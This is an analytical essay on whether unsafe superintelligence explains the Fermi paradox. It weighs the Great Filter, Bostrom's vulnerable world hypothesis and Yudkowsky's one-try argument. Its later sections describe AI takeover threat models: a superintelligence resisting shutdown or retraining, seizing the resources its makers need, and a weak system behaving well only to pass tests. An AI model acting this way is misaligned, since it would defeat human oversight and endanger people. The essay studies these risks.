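# Is unsafe superintelligence almost inevitable for a technological civilisation? The argument from technological filters and the Fermi paradox

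## What does the argument say, and which of its claims are separate?

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the vast number of places where intelligent life could have arisen and the lack of any sign of it beyond Earth. The Milky Way alone has on the order of 100 billion stars, many of them far older than the Sun, and astronomers have found no trace of another civilisation around any of them. One proposed explanation is that civilisations whose technology keeps advancing end up building artificial intelligence far more capable than themselves, lose control of it and perish. People who defend this idea often make two claims together: a forecast about any advanced technological civilisation, including humanity, and an explanation of why we have found no others. These claims rest on different premises, so it is consistent to accept one and reject the other.

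### Fermi's question and the silent sky

The physicist Enrico Fermi raised the question over lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, most probably in the summer of 1950. More than thirty years later, Jones's *Where Is Everybody?* gathered letters from the three physicists who ate with Fermi. They remembered his wording slightly differently (one version is "But where is everybody?"), but two of them recalled that the whole table understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. Herbert York recalled that Fermi then estimated the chance of an Earth-like planet, of life on such a planet, and of humans given life, as well as the likely duration of high technology. Fermi concluded that visitors ought to have come long ago and many times over. York also thought Fermi had offered some reasons why they had not, including that technological civilisation does not last long enough, but he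 warned Jones to discount this part of his memory.

The question has force because a civilisation could spread across the galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age. In *Where Are They?* (2008), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom considered self-replicating probes, unmanned craft that land, mine raw materials and build copies of themselves to send onwards. They could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years if they travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, or within perhaps twenty million years at a hundredth. Some planets had a head start of billions of years on Earth.

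Astronomers look for technosignatures, observable signs of technology such as narrow-band radio signals, laser pulses or the waste heat of very large structures. They have found none. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, point out that Earth's own present signs would be hard to detect across astronomical distances, so a galaxy with a few quiet civilisations like ours would look much as the real one does. But a civilisation that spread from star to star should have arrived here or altered what telescopes see. The lack of detections is therefore much stronger evidence against expanding civilisations than against quiet ones.

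The usual way of organising the guesswork is an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down in 1961:

N = R\* × f<sub>p</sub> × n<sub>e</sub> × f<sub>l</sub> × f<sub>i</sub> × f<sub>c</sub> × L

- N is the number of civilisations in the Milky Way now sending out detectable signals.
- R\* is the rate at which the galaxy forms stars, per year.
- f<sub>p</sub> is the fraction of stars with planets.
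- n<sub>e</sub> is the average number of planets in each such system with an environment suitable for life.
- f<sub>l</sub> is the fraction of those planets on which life arises.
- f<sub>i</sub> is the fraction of living planets that produce intelligence.
- f<sub>c</sub> is the fraction of those on which a technology detectable from afar develops.
- L is the number of years for which a civilisation keeps signalling.

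Observations constrain the first three factors of the Drake equation fairly well; Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, estimates their product at about 0.1 a year. The other factors are barely constrained. Astronomers often put the product of the next three at about 0.1 too, while biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If AI destroys civilisations early, it lowers the last factor, L, the length of time a civilisation is detectable. The equation has no factor for a civilisation that survives and spreads, the possibility on which the economist Robin Hanson based his account.

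### The Great Filter

*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998), whose first version dates from 1996, lists nine stages on the path from dead matter to a civilisation that fills the visible universe: a suitable star system, a reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple single cells, complex single cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present position, and an explosion of colonies. As far as anyone can see, nothing around any of the billion trillion stars in our past universe has completed this path. At least one stage must therefore be very improbable, and the Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever makes it so. *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news* (Hanson, 2021) restates the end point as a civilisation "big and visible on astronomical scales", so a species can fail to pass the filter without dying out.

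Hanson argued that specialists have a plausible account of every stage. Biologists can explain how cells and brains came about, and technologists can explain how our descendants might reach the stars. Together, these accounts imply that we should see many other civilisations. We see none, so at least one account is wrong. If the improbable stages are behind us (an early filter), humanity has already been lucky and its prospects may be good. If they are still ahead (a late filter), nearly every civilisation that reaches our stage fails before it spreads to the stars.

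Hanson illustrated the size of the filter with nine hard biological steps and two further hurdles: having the right planet around the right star at the beginning, and avoiding self-destruction at the end. Each has a one per cent chance of success. Wilman and colleagues multiply these chances to get 10<sup>−22</sup>, which is about one success among all the stars in the observable universe. In this illustration humanity has a one per cent chance of avoiding self-destruction, but the filter need not be spread evenly across the steps.

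We can't infer the division from how long each step took on Earth, because the longest step was not necessarily the hardest. Hanson showed this with the example of someone who has one hour to pick five locks in order, by trial and error, when the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. They will almost always run out of time. In the rare hours when they open all five, the fourth and fifth locks take the same time on average, about 0.24 hours each, even though the fifth is ten times harder. Earth is like one of those successful hours, so we can't use the gaps between its great evolutionary steps to work out which of the hard ones was nearly impossible.

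Bostrom hoped that probes would find Mars sterile, because life that arose there independently would suggest that more of the filter lies after the origin of life, and possibly ahead of us. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the odds against the whole path are 10<sup>22</sup> to one and that the origin of simple life accounts for a factor of 10<sup>10</sup>. If a probe then found microbes on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth, two origins in one planetary system would suggest that life starts easily, perhaps on one suitable planet in ten. The sky would be as empty as before, so a factor of 10<sup>9</sup> would have to move to some later stage. That stage might be the origin of complex cells, which is already behind us, or it might be in our future. The more advanced the fossil, the fewer past stages could account for the improbability, and Bostrom thought the remains of a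 vertebrate would be the worst news ever printed. Life that had travelled between the two planets on a meteorite would not be evidence that life starts easily. Life on Earth isn't such evidence either, because every observer, however rare observers are, lives on a planet where life arose. Even if Mars is barren, there may be one severe filter behind us and another ahead, as Bostrom allowed.

### From a late filter to an AI filter

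Few disasters could be a late filter. The disaster has to be permanent, because a thousand-year setback is trivial on planets with a billion-year head start. It also has to strike practically every civilisation. Bostrom argued that asteroid impacts don't qualify, since some civilisations would be lucky and go on to colonise the galaxy. He thought the most likely candidate was a technology that virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations eventually discover and whose discovery leads almost universally to existential disaster. He did not say which technology. "Superintelligent general artificial intelligence with destructive goals" appears in his list of existential risks, along with nuclear war and a genetically engineered superbug.

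Hanson's essay had treated thinking machines more hopefully, as the likely passengers of the first fast starships. Later authors applied Bostrom's two conditions to various technologies. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) applied them to engineered biology. In one of its examples, which implies a risk of roughly one in a thousand each year, half of all civilisations stop communicating within about 700 years, and only one in 10<sup>24</sup> is still communicating after 56,000 years. Michael Bennett connected artificial superintelligence with the Fermi paradox in 2021, and in 2023 M. M. Bailey asked, in a paper addressed to the intelligence community, whether AI could be the Great Filter. Garrett, an astronomer at Manchester, published the best-known version of the idea in 2024, adding the claim that civilisations build superintelligence before they can settle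 other planets.

Later papers have taken the idea in different directions. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) broadens it by proposing, explicitly as speculation, that general intelligence itself is the filter. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) raise the difficulty that machines could travel between the stars whether or not their makers survived.

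### Superintelligence and unsafe superintelligence

A superintelligence is an artificial system that, in nearly every field, far exceeds the best minds of the species that built it. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. The definition leaves open how the system works, whether it is conscious and whether it has a body. Since "nearly every field" includes engineering and the design of AI, a superintelligence could presumably improve itself and run its own industry. Garrett finds it hard to imagine that it would need continued support from living beings.

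An unsafe superintelligence, which many writers call unaligned, is one whose goals conflict with its makers' survival or interests and which they cannot correct. Both conditions are needed, because the makers could repair bad goals if they could still retrain the system or switch it off, and they would survive a system they could not correct if its goals were good for them. The system does not have to hate its makers. In Garrett's scenario it pursues computational efficiency, and living things take up energy and space. The definition excludes some AI disasters, such as a nuclear war that rival states might start by handing decisions to fast but quite limited software.

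### The six premises

With these terms in place, the whole argument runs as follows.

1. Many civilisations reach humanity's present stage, early enough and near enough for us to see them by now if they had gone on to expand.
2. Nearly all of them go on to build superintelligence. None of the usual alternatives, such as dying of something else first or giving up the project for good, accounts for more than a few.
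3. Nearly all of the builders get there before they know how to make it safe.
4. The result destroys them, permanently.
5. What remains neither expands nor shows. This has to hold for the machine as well as for the ruins.
6. No civilisation escapes. The words "nearly all" in premises 2 and 3 leave room for exceptions, and this premise rules out any exception that spreads visibly into space.

### Two claims

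The threshold claim is that at some level of technology unsafe superintelligence becomes almost inevitable by default, meaning when a civilisation takes no unusual measures against it. The claim depends on premises 2 and 3, which make the unsafe machine nearly certain, on premise 4, which makes it a catastrophe, and on the absence of a reliable way out. A reliable way out would be a measure that most civilisations could find and keep up, such as a worldwide ban that holds or a method of alignment that arrives in time. Bostrom later proposed a version of the claim for technology in general, the vulnerable world hypothesis. The threshold claim does not depend on life elsewhere, and could be true even if Earth were the only inhabited world in the universe.

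The filter claim is that AI catastrophes are the main reason we observe no other civilisations. In the form set out here, it needs all six premises. For example, without the first there would be no civilisations for AI to remove, and without the fifth each catastrophe would replace one potential coloniser with another.

The sixth claim is more demanding than it looks. Suppose that 1,000 civilisations reach our stage and that each, independently, has a one per cent chance of avoiding ruin and expanding. A ruin rate of 99 per cent surely counts as almost inevitable, yet we should still expect ten expanding civilisations, and the chance of there being none is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance of there being none, each civilisation's chance of expanding would have to be about 1 in 1,400. So the threshold claim can hold while the filter claim fails, because a few civilisations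 avoid ruin and expand. The threshold claim can also hold if life almost never reaches our stage, in which case an earlier filter explains why we see no other civilisations. Or the unsafe machines themselves might expand, and finding a galaxy full of them would refute the filter claim but not the threshold claim.

The filter claim can also be true without the threshold claim, though in fewer cases. To explain the silence, premises 2 to 4 need only describe what in fact happened, whereas the threshold claim requires a strong tendency towards ruin. Suppose only ten civilisations ever reached our stage and built superintelligence, each with a one-in-five chance of making it safe and expanding. There is about a one-in-nine chance that all ten would fail. AI would then explain the silence, even though no level of technology had made ruin almost inevitable. This example depends on the number of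 civilisations being small. With 1,000 civilisations at the same odds, it is practically impossible that all would fail, so the filter claim, if true, would be strong evidence for something close to the threshold claim. If the filter claim covers any disaster caused by AI, as it does for some authors, it can more easily be true without the threshold claim, because wars fought with limited software could in principle leave the galaxy silent before anyone built a superintelligence.

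## Is there a level of technology that ruins civilisations by default?

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the counterpart to the threshold claim for technology in general, and it defines "by default" more exactly. It comes from a thought experiment about inventions that nobody can uninvent.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom puts humanity's not having drawn one down to luck, because we have no policy for avoiding black balls and cannot un-invent a technology. He allows that European ships and weapons amounted to a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia,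 but those peoples had not invented them.

His main illustration begins on 12 September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. But suppose anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. What could Szilard have done?

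If he keeps quiet, his colleagues will go on publishing the steps that lead to the discovery. If he tells them why they should stop, he spreads the discovery himself. Perhaps he and Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. The physicists who lose their jobs will then wonder what the secret is, and some will work it out and tell their friends. Scientists abroad will find it independently. The government could try to confiscate all glass and batteries, but glass is everywhere. In the better of Bostrom's two outcomes, people have abandoned the cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant police surveillance. In the worse one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb. Even then, anyone who rebuilt physics would find the secret again.

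Nobody in this story is unusually foolish. It differs from real history only in a fact about nature that nobody knew in 1933.

### What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, the world will at some point attain a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this condition by three features:

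- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states, particularly where vital security interests are involved.
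- **Diverse motives.** There are many independent actors with a recognisably human range of motives. Many of them pursue money, power or convenience, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Today's world has all three features. The anarchy exists both between states and within them, since even a well-run state fails to prevent every murder. We can only guess whether other civilisations live in the same condition. Competition under natural selection may well produce many independent actors with conflicting aims wherever intelligence evolves, but we have only one example, and Bostrom wrote the third feature with humans in mind.

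Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts for over a decade. That 15 per cent is more than double the share of humanity that died in the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world output by perhaps 15 per cent at most, and economies made up most of the loss well within a decade. Bostrom still chose thresholds well below extinction, because he wanted to know when the danger would justify drastic remedies such as intense surveillance or a world government. Many people who dislike both would accept them to prevent a nuclear holocaust.

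This bar is too low for the threshold claim. A population that lost 15 per cent of its members and then grew by one per cent a year would make up the loss in about sixteen years. The threshold claim requires something closer to the existential version, which Bostrom mentions and sets aside. In that version, the default result at some level of technology is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent ruin of its prospects. The existential version implies the ordinary one, but someone could think that a war with a billion deaths is nearly certain at some level of technology and still think extinction unlikely. So the near misses of the Cold War are good evidence that a world like ours can come close to devastation, but much weaker evidence about permanent ruin.

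Even the existential version does not quite match the threshold claim. A superintelligence that replaced humanity would itself be Earth-originating intelligence, so such intelligence would not have gone extinct. The replacement would be an existential catastrophe only if it permanently ruined the prospects for anything of value. A permanent worldwide tyranny could also count as an existential catastrophe, even without superintelligence.

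Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis "an open question", although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also says that it does not imply doom. Its "unless" clause allows for a civilisation that restricts dangerous research, changes people's motives, or greatly strengthens its policing and global governance. A vulnerability may also close when someone invents affordable protection against it. The hypothesis gives no date, so no run of harmless inventions could refute it. Judging its plausibility requires looking at how a technology might do the damage.

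### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom's "easy nukes" story illustrates what he calls a **Type-1** vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A more destructive technology can be harder to use and still be a Type-1 vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead use that year to make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

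Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He suggests that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The effect is so small because we don't know how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with a new weapon. It might take one, or it might take thousands. If our uncertainty is spread evenly over four powers of ten, halving the residual moves us by 0.3 of a power of ten, which would prevent the devastation in only about 7 or 8 per cent of cases.

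A **Type-2a** vulnerability exists when a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so, as with a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear weapons that would survive a surprise attack, especially on submarines, so neither could escape retaliation by attacking first. If submarines had been easy to track and one nuclear blast could have destroyed other warheads at a much greater distance, whichever side struck first would have come through relatively unharmed. Each government would have known that the other had the same incentive to strike, and in a crisis fear alone could have started a war.

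In a **Type-2b** vulnerability, many actors each do a little damage, and the total is devastating. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours, in which ordinary driving, farming and industry heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. The people responsible would not have to be malicious or powerful. Bostrom suspects that if a private action would devastate civilisation once half the world did it, a saving of less than one per cent of income might be enough to tempt that many people. He adds that complex life could probably not have evolved on a planet with such a sensitive climate, because carbon dioxide was once about ten times as abundant as it is now. An industrial gas that barely occurs in nature would be a more realistic example.

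The remaining kind, **Type-0**, is a technology with a hidden risk that causes devastation by accident when people first use it. Bostrom imagines a particle physics experiment that starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Before the American Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, physicists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would not contribute. In 1942, Edward Teller had suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the calculations that ruled this out were correct. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

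Bostrom classes a disaster as an accident (Type-0) only if it would have happened even had the actors all been cooperating. Suppose that in 1945 the leaders of the Manhattan Project had believed there was a one per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and had tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first. If the atmosphere had burned, nobody would have intended it, but Bostrom would still count the disaster as the result of a race (Type-2a), because rivalry made them take the risk.

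### Where unsafe superintelligence fits

Bostrom says little about AI in his paper, and he does not argue there that superintelligence is a black ball. In an endnote to the Manhattan Project example, he gives superintelligence as a possible real-world case of the same kind. In unfavourable circumstances, the leading developer in a race might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and giving up its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. In the main text, he lists AI with biological weapons and swarms of killer drones as technologies that might one day recreate the incentives of the safe first strike. In other notes, he mentions that AI could help locate an enemy's nuclear forces, or could free a tyrant from depending on human police and workers. AI also runs the surveillance system he imagines as a remedy.

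The race to build superintelligence is nevertheless the most natural place to look for ruin by default. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how the idea of a contest between the United States and China has taken hold in American politics. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans). Rendall and colleagues warn that racing could end with the rival ahead, with a war, or with humans losing control of the machines because the competitors skimped on safety. They also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. This bears on whether ruin comes by default, because it suggests that the incentive to race depends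 partly on what each government believes about the other and need not always be present.

This race also differs from the safe first strike, because a country that strikes first with nuclear weapons does better than if it had waited to be hit, whereas the builder of an unsafe superintelligence dies with everyone else. Nobody has a reason to build a machine they know to be unsafe unless they believe a rival is about to build one at least as bad. A race can therefore produce an unsafe superintelligence only if somebody misjudges the machine or gambles on it.

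Such a misjudgement introduces the hidden danger of Type-0. The danger can stay hidden even when people accept the risk in general, because they can still be mistaken about a particular machine. The designers of Castle Bravo knew that they were working with something dangerous, and they still got the yield wrong. The risk from AI has also been publicly acknowledged. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that prominent AI researchers signed a public warning about extinction in May 2023, and that the UN Secretary-General responded within two weeks. Yet Rendall and colleagues describe present assessments of what AI systems can do as imprecise and often inaccurate. If the most careful tests that a united world could devise would still pass an unsafe machine, a treaty between the rivals would not be enough to prevent the disaster.

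Superintelligence could also cause Type-2b harm. Firms, armies and ministries might each hand over a few more decisions to machines because their competitors had done so. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim cites an argument by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, that competition makes excluding humans from these decisions unavoidable. Many small delegations could leave a civilisation unable to correct its machines, which is one of the two conditions that make a superintelligence unsafe. They would not by themselves create the other condition, which is that the machines' goals conflict with their makers' survival.

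Last, if the cost of building a superintelligence kept falling, small groups could eventually build one. In one respect this would be worse than easy nukes, because an overconfident hobbyist with good intentions could build an unsafe superintelligence, and far more people are overconfident than want to blow up a city. But a civilisation reaches this stage only after it has survived the period when only a few powers could afford to build a superintelligence. The risk from small groups therefore matters most to civilisations that hope never to build one.

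So unsafe superintelligence does not fit neatly into one type. The race and the hidden danger together seem to me to best describe how the first one might arise. Falling costs would still be a problem for anyone who escapes both.

### Ruin without a black ball

Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, objects that the picture of the urn is too narrow. Even a proof that no single invention is black would not make civilisation safe, because a large enough pile of white and grey balls might bring it down. His reason is that new technologies depend on older ones. Suppose that a system needs all N of its components and that component number i fails, independently of the others, with probability F<sub>i</sub> in a given period. The chance that the whole system fails in that period is

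1 − (1 − F<sub>1</sub>)(1 − F<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − F<sub>N</sub>)

If 100 components each have an independent one per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 63 per cent. A family farm once depended on little more than the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and it could borrow from the neighbours. A modern farm may need satellites, specialised chips and distant servers, which can fail for every farm at once. Often nobody knows where the weak points are. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, car makers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down.

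Manheim doubts that markets will correct this. A firm can lose no more than its own value if it fails, so it spends less on resilience than would be best for everyone who depends on it. The money it does spend makes failures rarer, which gives complexity more time to build up between them. Returning to simpler methods is also hard, because the old equipment has been scrapped and the people who could operate it have retired. He concludes that if technological development continues indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse could become practically certain.

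He acknowledges that he would be wrong if new technologies began to favour robustness over efficiency in every critical system, if society became so rich that backups cost almost nothing, or if engineers learned to find weak points before they fail. For a whole civilisation to collapse, failures must also spread from one system to another or have a common cause.

Bostrom could fairly reply that his formal statement refers to "a set of capabilities" and so already covers an accumulation of harmless inventions. Manheim presents his hypothesis as an addition to Bostrom's. The two differ more over remedies, because policing cannot fix a brittle supply chain. The arithmetic assumes no backups. If each of the 100 components had a spare that was just as reliable and failed independently, the chance of failure would drop from 63 per cent to about one per cent. Manheim grants that engineers have made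 computer networks robust in this way, but answers that they can plan only for the faults they expect. That is a fair reason to expect bad surprises, but it falls well short of showing that complete collapse is nearly certain.

The important question for the threshold claim is whether such a collapse would be permanent. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes a weaker worry, in which collapse is not inevitable but each attempt to rebuild an advanced society might be harder than the last. If rebuilding eventually became impossible, civilisations would fall before reaching superintelligence, leaving fewer for AI to destroy. Otherwise, the collapse would only postpone the danger from AI.

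*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) puts engineered biology in the same position. It argues that specialised software, well below the level of superintelligence, will help dangerous biotechnology to advance and spread, and that the longer this goes on, the less risk is left for superintelligence to add. An AI breakthrough could even reduce the risk from superintelligence by making the biological risk worse. The arithmetic is correct. If engineered diseases permanently ended 80 civilisations out of 100, superintelligence could end at most 20. But the diseases would have to come before superintelligence, and the collapse would have to be permanent. A plague that spared a few remote communities might leave people who could rebuild. The argument also gives no reason to doubt the vulnerable world hypothesis, since it only replaces one civilisation-ending technology with another.

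### Would every civilisation get there?

A black ball does harm only if somebody draws it, and the usual reason for thinking somebody will is the technological completion conjecture, which Bostrom (2009) proposed in *The Future of Humanity*. It holds that unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities" that possible technologies could provide. Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where you pour determines where the sand piles up first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills. Even a neglected line of research becomes easier as instruments and general knowledge improve, until a tiny effort can complete it.

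The conjecture is about capabilities, so it does not predict that any particular device will exist or that a capability will be used. It also gives no dates. The summary in the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* covers all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow, which is a bolder claim because it leaves out "important" and "basic". Bostrom pointed out two ways in which his own wording could be false. Some possible technology might be so difficult that even endless effort would never achieve it, or people might continue to do research in general and yet never develop a particular technology that was within their reach. A lasting ban on superintelligence would require the second possibility.

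The conjecture resembles a mild form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and that societies have to adapt to it. One argument for determinism is that different people often make the same discovery independently. Spies helped the Soviet Union test an atomic bomb in 1949, but Bostrom notes that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. This shows how hard it is to keep a monopoly on a discovery. It is weaker evidence about what civilisations on other planets would discover, because Soviet and American physicists had learned from the same journals, and after Hiroshima everyone knew that a bomb would work.

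Societies that had no contact make a better test. After more than ten thousand years of separation from Eurasia, the peoples of the Americas had independently developed farming, cities and writing, but not the ocean-going ships and guns that Europeans arrived with. So some inventions seem to recur, although the timing can differ by thousands of years.

Another argument is that competition leaves states little choice about adopting powerful technology. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion by others. A government that disliked a powerful technology would then have to adopt it anyway or risk defeat. But most states rely on technology invented abroad, so this pressure better explains why inventions spread than why they are made. The pressure also depends on rivalry,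 so a single government ruling a whole planet would face much less of it.

Historians have reasons to resist determinism. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns military historians that when they look back from a weapon that won a war, they can start to see the steps towards it as necessary without noticing. Bostrom accepts that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or not at all, with a slow trickle of inventions instead. He also allows that there may be forks at which technology could go either way.

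A late Industrial Revolution matters little on the timescale of the galaxy. A civilisation could escape the threshold only by stopping its technological advance for good. Bostrom thinks such a plateau is less likely over longer periods, although a very stable regime with extensive surveillance powers might maintain it. A civilisation that stopped in this way would be a counterexample to the premise that nearly all civilisations at our stage go on to build superintelligence, but not to the threshold claim, which is about civilisations whose technology keeps advancing.

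Fisher and Severini are wary of the word "inevitable" for a different reason. They separate people who think AI is certain to transform society from those, like Bostrom, who think it only likely. Bostrom's view depends on technological development continuing on its present course and on superintelligence being feasible, and he admits that neither can be guaranteed. The more confident predictions have a long history. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production to a law of accelerating progress, and expected the curve to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini add that belief in inevitability creates pressure to build the technology first. If they are right, some of the momentum towards superintelligence on Earth comes from people's expectations, which another civilisation might not share.

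Even if the completion conjecture is true, it doesn't establish the threshold claim. A technology that would make superintelligence safe, if one is possible, is surely an important capability too, so a civilisation that continued its research for long enough would obtain it. But a civilisation that built an unsafe superintelligence first could not continue its research. As Bostrom says of dangerous technologies in general, even if all of them are bound to arrive, it can still matter a great deal whether the protection arrives before the threat.

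## Why might unsafe superintelligence arrive before the means to make it safe?

Unsafe superintelligence might come first for one technical reason and two social ones. A civilisation can make machines more capable by trial and error, but it cannot make the most dangerous ones safe that way. Competition also rewards haste, and more and more people may become able to build a dangerous machine. Even a united world would face the technical problem, and solving it might not be enough, because a divided world might still build an unsafe machine.

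### Only one try

A developer who wants a machine to write better software can let it try, see where it fails, adjust it and let it try again. Most of the failures do little harm. Much safety work happens the same way, because people can notice a weak system misbehaving and correct it. But if a system powerful enough to destroy its makers goes badly wrong, nobody is left to correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

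Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares making superintelligence safe to launching a space probe. NASA approved the Mars Observer mission in 1984 and launched it in 1992. The probe flew for 330 days and fell silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had vacuum chambers, experience from earlier probes and all the physics it needed, but it could not reproduce eleven months of spaceflight on the ground.

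Developers who plan to correct a superintelligence after switching it on might make an early error that removes their ability to correct later ones. NASA lost the ability to correct its Viking 1 lander in a similar way. Engineers had designed the lander to receive new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no more updates, including one to repair the mistake.

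A further problem with testing AI is that the system may understand the test. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to decide whether to trust them with a billion. An intelligent thief would return the ten dollars. Similarly, a system too weak to defeat its makers has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it could defeat them.

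These examples show that careful people can fail at a task they get to attempt only once, but not how often to expect failure. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before the fatal update. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay accepted that there would be a first critical try, and said the disagreement was about how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will still hold for stronger ones. A commenter in *The Rocket Alignment Problem Part 2* makes a similar point with a rocket that has to fly correctly the first time with twice the thrust of any rocket yet tested. That would be hard, but how hard depends on how well engineers understand rockets.

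Yudkowsky replies that NASA understood space far better than anyone understands what happens inside an AI. NASA's engineers would refuse to make a contagious virus that stops people ageing, because science has no adequate theory of what such a virus would look like. This seems a strong reason not to attempt superintelligence now, but it is a weaker reason to think that nearly every civilisation will attempt it too early, because understanding can improve in the meantime.

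### Why its goals might conflict with its makers'

Having only one try would matter less if most superintelligences were likely to be harmless. The usual argument that they would not be is that very different goals can require the same resources. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if there isn't enough energy for all the painting and cutting, they become rivals. A system with almost any sufficiently ambitious goal could use more energy and matter, including what its makers need to live. It would also have a reason to resist being switched off or retrained, because either would make it less likely to achieve its present goal.

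Grace sets out the basic case for extinction risk in three steps before criticising it:

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, because such systems are useful and because training may produce them even when nobody intends it.
2. Their goals will probably be disastrous for humans, because we don't know how to specify good goals or how to give them to a machine, and even small errors may be ruinous.
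3. Such systems could take control of the future, either quickly through much greater ability or slowly by accumulating money and power.

The strongest version of this case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that humans will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review, says much of the book repeats a story that Yudkowsky's circle worked out between 2005 and 2008, in which the values designers tried to give a machine become unrecognisable as it rapidly improves itself. Keeping humans alive is then unlikely to be the most efficient way for the machine to achieve its goals.

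The book's central prediction, quoted in *Counting Arguments and AI*, is that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and roughly the present understanding of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore be right about humanity in the 2020s even if the threshold claim is false, because that claim also requires other civilisations to reach superintelligence with similarly poor methods and understanding.

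According to a review in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Grace's objections are relevant to all three.

### Where the basic case might fail

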